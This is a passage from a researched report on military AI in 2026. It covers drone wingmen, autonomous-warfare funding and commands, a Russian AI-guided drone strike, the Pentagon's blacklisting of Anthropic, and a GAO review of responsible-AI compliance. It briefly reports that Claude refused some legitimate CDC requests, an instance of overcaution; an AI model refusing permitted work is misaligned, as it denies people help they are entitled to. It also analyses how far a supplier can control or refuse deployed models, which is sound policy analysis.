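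| Russian Molniya drones with an AI module | Yes | Yes, near a place the operator chose | Yes, according to Ukrainian investigators | Combat trials since May 2026 |

### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. There are two designs, Anduril's Fury and General Atomics' Vengeance. The Air Force awarded both companies their first production contracts in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). For fiscal 2027, it requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $1.37 billion for further research and development.

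The first Fury left the production line at Anduril's Ohio factory in July, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026). By September the companies had 150 aircraft of the two types in production, and the Air Force wanted about 500 by 2032, according to *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu* on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz. The Air Force is building these aircraft while still testing them, which carries some risk. In April a Vengeance crashed because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Vengeance flight tests resumed in May.

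An operator gives a Fury tasks, supervises it and steps in when necessary, while software navigates, avoids obstacles and keeps to the flight profile. At an exercise in Nevada in July, one airman learned to launch and recover the aircraft in a few hours of training. Other members of the team ran the mission through Anduril's Lattice software, so that training did not prepare anyone to direct a Fury in combat.

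The Fury has also flown alongside F-35s, but the F-35 pilots did not control it. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, wrote that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team. General Atomics is further ahead here, since it has shown an F-35 controlling one of its older drones by satellite link.

The Fury and the Vengeance have both now fired a missile. In July a Fury launched an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a Vengeance had fired one from its internal weapons bay at another digital target. Because the targets were simulated, these tests show that the aircraft can release a missile on command, but give no evidence that their software could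 tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

In its announcement of the July test, reposted as EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force says that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes each decision to release them. But General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, says in the same announcement that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

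These statements are compatible if a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and orders the shot, and software then handles the steps up to release. That would make the drone semi-autonomous. But "parameters" could also mean a block of airspace and a type of aircraft. The software would then choose the target, which would probably require senior review. The promise that humans will make release decisions favours the first reading, but it is a statement of policy. The Air Force has not said whether anything in the aircraft would physically prevent a launch without an operator's order.

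The answer will matter more if these drones attack ground targets, which are easier to misidentify. In September, Newdick (2026) reported in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions* that new pictures showed the Fury with air-to-ground weapons.

### Replicator and the $55 billion request

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within 24 months to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Three years later, the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it has any.

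The department also does not appear to have published a count of what Replicator delivered, so outsiders cannot check whether the programme met its goal. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reported in October 2026 that Hegseth wanted to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions. This suggests that the department was by then buying thousands, but that figure covers every programme and does not show how many systems came from Replicator or arrived on time. Even a full count would not show how many could select a target.

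Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, has the job of quickly developing, testing and fielding large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Its budget was $225 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for almost $55 billion, about 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

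Much of that money would not go on weapons that select their own targets. ExecutiveGov breaks down $53.6 billion of drone funding, which appears to be the bulk of the same request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

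Collaborative autonomy, the only line with autonomy in its name, makes up about 8 per cent of the total. The first line could also include drones with targeting software, but the published figures don't separate them from drones that a person steers.

Congress has not approved anything close to this amount. The administration put the $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion defence package that it hoped to pass by *reconciliation*, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. In June the House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated" and gave the group $1 billion in its regular spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The full House later passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according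 to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*.

In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion for the group (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Even if Congress added this to the House's $1 billion, the total would be about 7 per cent of the request. The larger package had little chance by then. Many Republicans did not want to add to the national debt in their final weeks in power, according to *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026). Negotiations over regular spending were also deadlocked three weeks before the 11 December funding deadline, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026).

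Still, $1 billion would be more than four times the group's previous budget. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has also said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones (Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). If Congress rejects the big package, the expansion would continue, though probably more slowly and on a smaller scale.

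### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has also reorganised the offices that buy these systems. Around the start of July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A portfolio manager oversees a group of related programmes, and this one reports directly to the department's leaders. The office is small. It recommends where money should go and is testing a new way of buying, while the military services keep most of the funds and run most of the programmes, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review.

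On 30 September, Hegseth put this office in charge of Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said that the command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money and purchasing that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November:

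| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for initial operations |

The president can create a combatant command without new legislation, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. But the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special purchasing powers may need a new law. If Congress refuses, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo. The new command could therefore have a commander but have to rely on the services to buy most of its equipment.

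Support in Congress is divided. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and robotics careers, but narrower purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the plan's prospects in the bill as weak.

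Mark Cancian, an analyst at CSIS, thinks a combatant command is the wrong structure for the job, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. Combatant commands normally operate forces, but this one would mainly buy equipment. He would prefer an organization like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. He also thinks a distant headquarters should not take over drone operations, because drones have to work closely with the units around them.

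The Senate draft would also give the command authority over operational testing. The command, which exists to spread autonomous systems quickly, would then help judge whether they were ready. The Pentagon's independent test office would be a natural check on the command, but it may soon have far less money.

### What the new orders leave out

Published accounts of these memos cover money, careers, purchasing and deadlines, but not human control over the use of force. The November memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost.

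Directive 3000.09 still applies to every weapon these offices buy despite this omission, and an order about who buys drones is not an obvious place to say who may fire them. But the directive is due for revision, and the officials responsible for expanding autonomy have asked for changes. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst, its Republican chair, said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

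His examples were autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Like the missiles that Aegis shoots down, these targets are clearly military, so the examples are weak support for relaxing the rules on a drone that hunts trucks.

In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues that many people in the department wrongly believe it bans autonomous weapons or requires a person in the loop, and that this belief has held back the weapons' development. If he is right, misplaced caution, along with the state of the technology, helps explain why the United States has not fielded these weapons. The Pentagon could correct the misunderstanding without changing the rules.

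Whether the US Army's plans include weapons that select their own targets depends largely on definitions. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, told officials to prioritise fielding several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including "fires", the Army's term for artillery, rockets and missiles (Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026)). One of its headquarters, I Corps, will test an autonomous fires battery, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing*.

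Neither account explains what an autonomous battery would do by itself. A launcher that drove itself to its firing position, received its coordinates and waited for a soldier's order would not be an autonomous weapon, but one whose software found targets and fired at them would be, and would probably need senior review.

The Army's recent trials have been more cautious than the phrase "autonomous fires" suggests. At Fort Bragg, soldiers tested autonomous trucks, drone swarms, obstacle-clearing robots and a counter-drone turret that fired only with a person's authorisation. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) also describes a two-week simulation in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed group of ground robots and aircraft. Their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The result is encouraging for small teams, but nobody has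 yet shown that a whole brigade can fight this way.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had sent it to the petrol station and that its onboard software had then chosen what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Most of the public information about the strike comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises.

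The Molniya drones that investigators examined carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can run image-recognition software, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was in a group of about six that emitted no radio signals. Ukrainian officials said its module was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

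The code is the strongest part of this evidence, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates does not need to recognise propane tanks. The missing antenna is consistent with such a drone, and the Jetson module could be there only to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

The conclusion still depends heavily on one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the make of their modules from photographs, but the published article did not show the drone that killed the three civilians. Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

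The software's choice of target does not seem to have caused these deaths. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The people who launched it had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. If the drone had hit the propane tanks as intended, it might have killed more people.

It is also debatable whether this drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the target was the petrol station, an operator selected it and the software only picked the point of impact, but if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. The second reading better describes the danger, because the drone's code would probably have let it do the same thing anywhere its operators sent it, including places with no military value. *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*, from the Polish outlet Interia, reports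 that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone more modestly as a pre-programmed tool trained to track particular objects.

Most drones in the war in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target. Meduza reports that until now Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets in the last stage of flight. Ukraine's new interceptors, which attack incoming drones, automate much of the interception, but Ukraine's defence ministry says the operator selects the target and gives the order to engage.

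Both countries are testing weapons that go further. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukraine had recently tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers "in autonomous mode" as early as 2024, but does not say whether an operator had first selected them as targets. If no operator had, autonomous weapons were killing people in this war two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

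The price of the computer is unlikely to hold either side back. Some versions of the Jetson Orin cost as little as $249, and Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. Reliability may be a bigger obstacle, since this drone could not get past an apartment building. People in Zaporizhzhia have also begun putting up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping the recognition software will fail to recognize them.

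## Can the supplier of an AI model limit its military use?

A supplier can write limits into its contract and train a model to refuse some tasks, but it can do little to enforce the contract once the model is running on a classified network. The Pentagon can also buy from someone else if it dislikes the limits. In 2026 it banned Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, from its supply chain. One federal court found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, and another upheld a ban under a different law.

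### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. The terms for military users allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance with those limits in place.

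The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's order of 9 January then extended the demand to all AI suppliers. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

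On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

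On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Formal designations under two laws followed in early March, and Pentagon components had 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

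### Two laws and two rulings

The courts reached different results partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions or "otherwise manipulate" it |
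| Ruling | Designation unlawful (Lin, California, 27 August) | Designation lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September, by two votes to one) |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. She pointed out that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

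The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did not think Anthropic's motives mattered. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like sabotage, which the law lists beside it.

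The majority's reading applies far beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the government could apply the label to an online software company merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. It also reports that the court found no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, which the judges attributed to the contract dispute. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is plausible for her reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree on retaliation. Lin was also judging a wider set of measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

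Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision appears to have been made public by early December, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

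Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction except the two prohibitions.

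### What can a supplier actually prevent?

Much of the government's original case rested on the fear that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Whether a supplier can do that depends on where the model runs. The table compares a supplier's own online service with Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it.

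| Method | On the supplier's own service | With Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Takes effect in every conversation | Still takes effect, but the Pentagon tests each model before approving it |
| Filters on requests | Can detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and block nothing |
| Account controls | The supplier can suspend or narrow access | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model |
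| Updates | The supplier can change the model or its safeguards | The model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it |
| Terms of use | The supplier can watch for breaches | Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model |

On a classified network, training is the only technical method left. Developers reward the model during training for declining certain requests, and the model keeps this tendency to refuse wherever it runs. Such refusals can be clumsy. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or even careless.

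Refusal training is also poorly suited to Anthropic's two prohibitions. Suppose a targeting program sends Claude a picture of a truck and asks whether it is a missile launcher. Claude cannot tell from the question whether an officer will read the answer or a drone will use it to decide whether to fire. Training Claude to refuse all such questions would make it useless for ordinary intelligence work, which Anthropic allows.

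The prohibitions depended on the contract because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. It would probably have learned of a breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press. The D.C. Circuit's fear that Anthropic might train restrictions into a future model is more realistic than Michael's fear of sabotage during an operation. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it would have a chance to discover the restrictions and keep the old version.

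### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His judgment calls for some caution because he was describing a rival on the day he lost a major customer. Three days before the break, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

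By February 2025, Google, which had left Project Maven in 2018, had dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons, according to a report in The Verge that Wei and Shu (2026) cite in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

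Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause permits lethal autonomous warfare wherever it is legal, and no American law bans autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms prohibited such warfare regardless of its legality. A supplier could accept the clause and add a promise that the Pentagon will follow its own policy on human judgment. But that policy allows autonomous weapons and is due for revision, so the Pentagon would still decide how much the promise restricted it.

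### The supplier clauses in NSPM-11

Drawing on this dispute, the White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this a ban on "kill switches". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the previous administration's policy had left forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

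If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, including its work as a subcontractor. They can do this for breach of contract or because the government no longer wants the contract. An agency may grant a waiver of up to one year if national security requires it to keep working with the company, for instance for an urgent operation or to test a model. The agency's head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

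A static model on a classified network already meets most of these requirements, because the supplier can't access it. Refusal training is harder to classify. A model that declines a task in a sense prevents its own use, but if the Pentagon has tested the model, knows what it refuses and fields it anyway, the Pentagon has arguably approved the restriction. The memorandum doesn't mention contractual limits on use. Hegseth's January order rules those out, and a later secretary could withdraw that order without changing the memorandum.

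The same paragraph requires AI systems to be reliable, and reliability was Anthropic's stated concern about autonomous weapons. The memorandum does not specify what an agency should do when the supplier warns that a model isn't reliable enough for a task.

### Elected authority and technical knowledge

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company for a decision that cost lives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues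 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. That argument would apply equally to a supplier with worse values than Anthropic's, such as one that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

Amodei replies that the military should make operational decisions and that his two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him. This distinction works in clear cases but fails in borderline ones. For example, when drones hunt down a scattered tank formation, somebody has to decide whether the mission counts as autonomous warfare. If Anthropic's reading of the contract prevails, the company has a say in the operation.

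Michael says this problem came up in the negotiations. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Both accounts can be true, because whether an exception by telephone is a concession or a veto depends on whether one accepts the prohibition.

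Anthropic's best argument is that having authority over a weapon doesn't make it work. Amodei wrote that his limits came from knowledge of these models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer has usually seen its model fail in far more situations than any customer has. During the appeal, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this to support the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, but it is also a good reason to keep such models, whoever makes them, away from autonomous weapons.

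The argument from reliability supports a warning better than a prohibition, though. Anthropic may know how often Claude misidentifies a truck, but a commander knows more about what will happen if nobody attacks it. The argument also covers only part of Anthropic's position. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main objection to mass surveillance was that the law had fallen behind the technology. That may well be right, but it is a political judgment, and a company has no special claim to make it for the country, though it can decline to sell, as any business can. Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about what the government may do to a company that declines, but Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

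### Would "decision sovereignty" settle it?

Wei and Shu propose a design that would make a supplier's limits matter less. They define *decision sovereignty* as the state's control over six things: which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when to change versions, what the system refuses or refers to a senior person, the records, and the final approval of any action. Commercial models would only analyse information and suggest options. State-owned software would route the work, apply the rules and hold proposals for approval, much like an execution gate. If a supplier withdrew or changed its terms, the state would replace its model and keep everything else.

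By this measure, the Pentagon already had much of its sovereignty when the dispute began. It approved each new version of Claude, and Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's requests nor switch the model off. Only the refusals trained into the model and the prohibitions in the contract limited the Pentagon's control. State-owned software can't remove a trained refusal, but it can send the task to a different model. That works only if the other model is good enough and its supplier accepts the task. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and according to a CNBC report the military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Replacing a model during a war is evidently difficult, even when the system's design treats it as a separate component.

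The proposal is also entirely conceptual. Wei and Shu report no experiments and withhold the methods behind their design as trade secrets, so nobody else can check whether it would work. Shu gives his affiliation as an institute named after the design.

Even if the design worked, it would answer the argument from elected authority much better than the argument from reliability. Replacing a supplier that says its model isn't ready with one that says nothing doesn't make the new model any more reliable. The design does offer some protection where weapons are involved, because it doesn't let a model's output trigger an attack without "designated human or institutional approval". If officials had to approve each attack, this would rule out the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support. But the state would control that rule and could relax it, or an institution could approve a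 whole class of targets in advance.

A final approval step offers far less protection against mass surveillance. Much of the harm happens when software combines millions of people's records, before anyone proposes an action that a person could reject.

For weapons, a contract could leave the decision to officials but require the supplier to hand over its test results for the intended use, including the failures. It could also require the Pentagon's independent test office to check those results before anyone fields the system. The officials accountable for the decision would then have the supplier's knowledge, though they could still ignore it. The proposed cut to the test office's budget would leave fewer people to do the checking.

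## Do defence programmes follow their own rules on responsible AI?

Defence programmes partly follow their own rules, as far as outsiders can tell. The best evidence is a survey in which officials described ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Most of the projects had begun to apply the department's guidelines, but some officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. The offices that are supposed to advise and check such projects are also short of staff.

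### Five principles and six tenets

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. They closely follow a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that had consulted experts for more than a year, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. The Pentagon's AI should be:

- *Responsible*: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
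- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: engineers design each system to fulfil its intended function, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow people or software to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

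Suppose an enemy starts hiding missile launchers under a new kind of netting, and a recognition program begins to label fuel tankers as launchers. To be governable, the program needs a way to reveal the change, such as regularly comparing its labels with what analysts later find. It also needs a way to limit the damage, perhaps by marking doubtful trucks as "unknown". The unit must also be able to turn it off, which is realistic only if staff can still do the work without it. But a person does not need to approve each action for the system to be governable.

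In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memo and added six tenets for putting them into practice. The tenets apply to the department's *components*, which are the armed services, agencies and commands that run most of its projects.

| Tenet | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability within each component and across the department |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
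| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk from design to retirement |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI as part of the official requirements for a system |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, companies and universities, and shared international norms |
| AI workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who understand responsible AI |

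The tenets have little legal weight. Alissa Czyz directed the survey of the ten projects for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In an NPR story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, she described the 2021 document as a memo and "not a department instruction", although the Pentagon had signalled that its staff should carry it out. A project manager who ignores the tenets therefore breaks no law. The 2020 principles have more force for AI in weapon systems, because Directive 3000.09 applies them there.

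A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to an office. By April 2026, 29 were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The tasks probably vary a lot in size, so the count is only a rough guide to how much work remains.

The Pentagon has changed what it means by "responsible". According to GAO's survey report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy specified that Responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A project can therefore move closer to the official definition by choosing a supplier with fewer restrictions, without testing the model any more thoroughly. The strategy also requires the department's AI office to bring existing guidance, including the tenets, into line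 with the strategy's orders.

### What ten officials told the auditors

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had requested it in a report on the defence bill for fiscal 2025. GAO surveyed ten components and asked each about one *use case*, a specific job for which the component uses or is developing AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that work on intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

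The officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Requirements for the system | Four said that none were aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
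| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

The six officials who had identified risks were following the guidelines in doing so. Any program that recognises targets can make mistakes, so an office that has found no risks may not have looked hard enough. As Czyz pointed out, some of the projects were at an early stage, which might explain why some of the four had found none.

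The answers about requirements are harder to interpret. A *requirement* is an official statement of what a system must do, and it shapes what developers build and testers check. For the recognition program, it might be to find 95 per cent of launchers in clear weather. If nobody also required the program to report its confidence or record its mistakes, its requirements would not reflect the tenets, but would not contradict them. The four officials may have meant only this. Even so, developers working to a budget and a deadline often leave out what nobody has required.

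The three "don't know" answers are the most worrying because the governable principle depends on monitoring. Someone has to notice that a program is mislabelling fuel tankers before anyone can switch it off for that reason. These officials did not rule out monitoring, and a project years from use may not have a plan yet. But monitoring is easier to build in early, since the software has to record its labels and someone has to collect the correct answers to compare them with.

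The favourable answers also need caution, because an oversight body established in guidance may never have met or stopped anything. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps official said that the tools for applying Responsible AI were not available on classified systems. An Air Force official said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data or algorithms. These problems would make it hard for even a willing team to follow the traceable principle.

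GAO updated its summaries of the projects until March 2026, but the survey closed five months before Hegseth's January strategy, so the answers can't show whether the strategy improved or worsened compliance.

### What can a sample of ten show?

Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026 but told GAO that the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common the problems are across the department.

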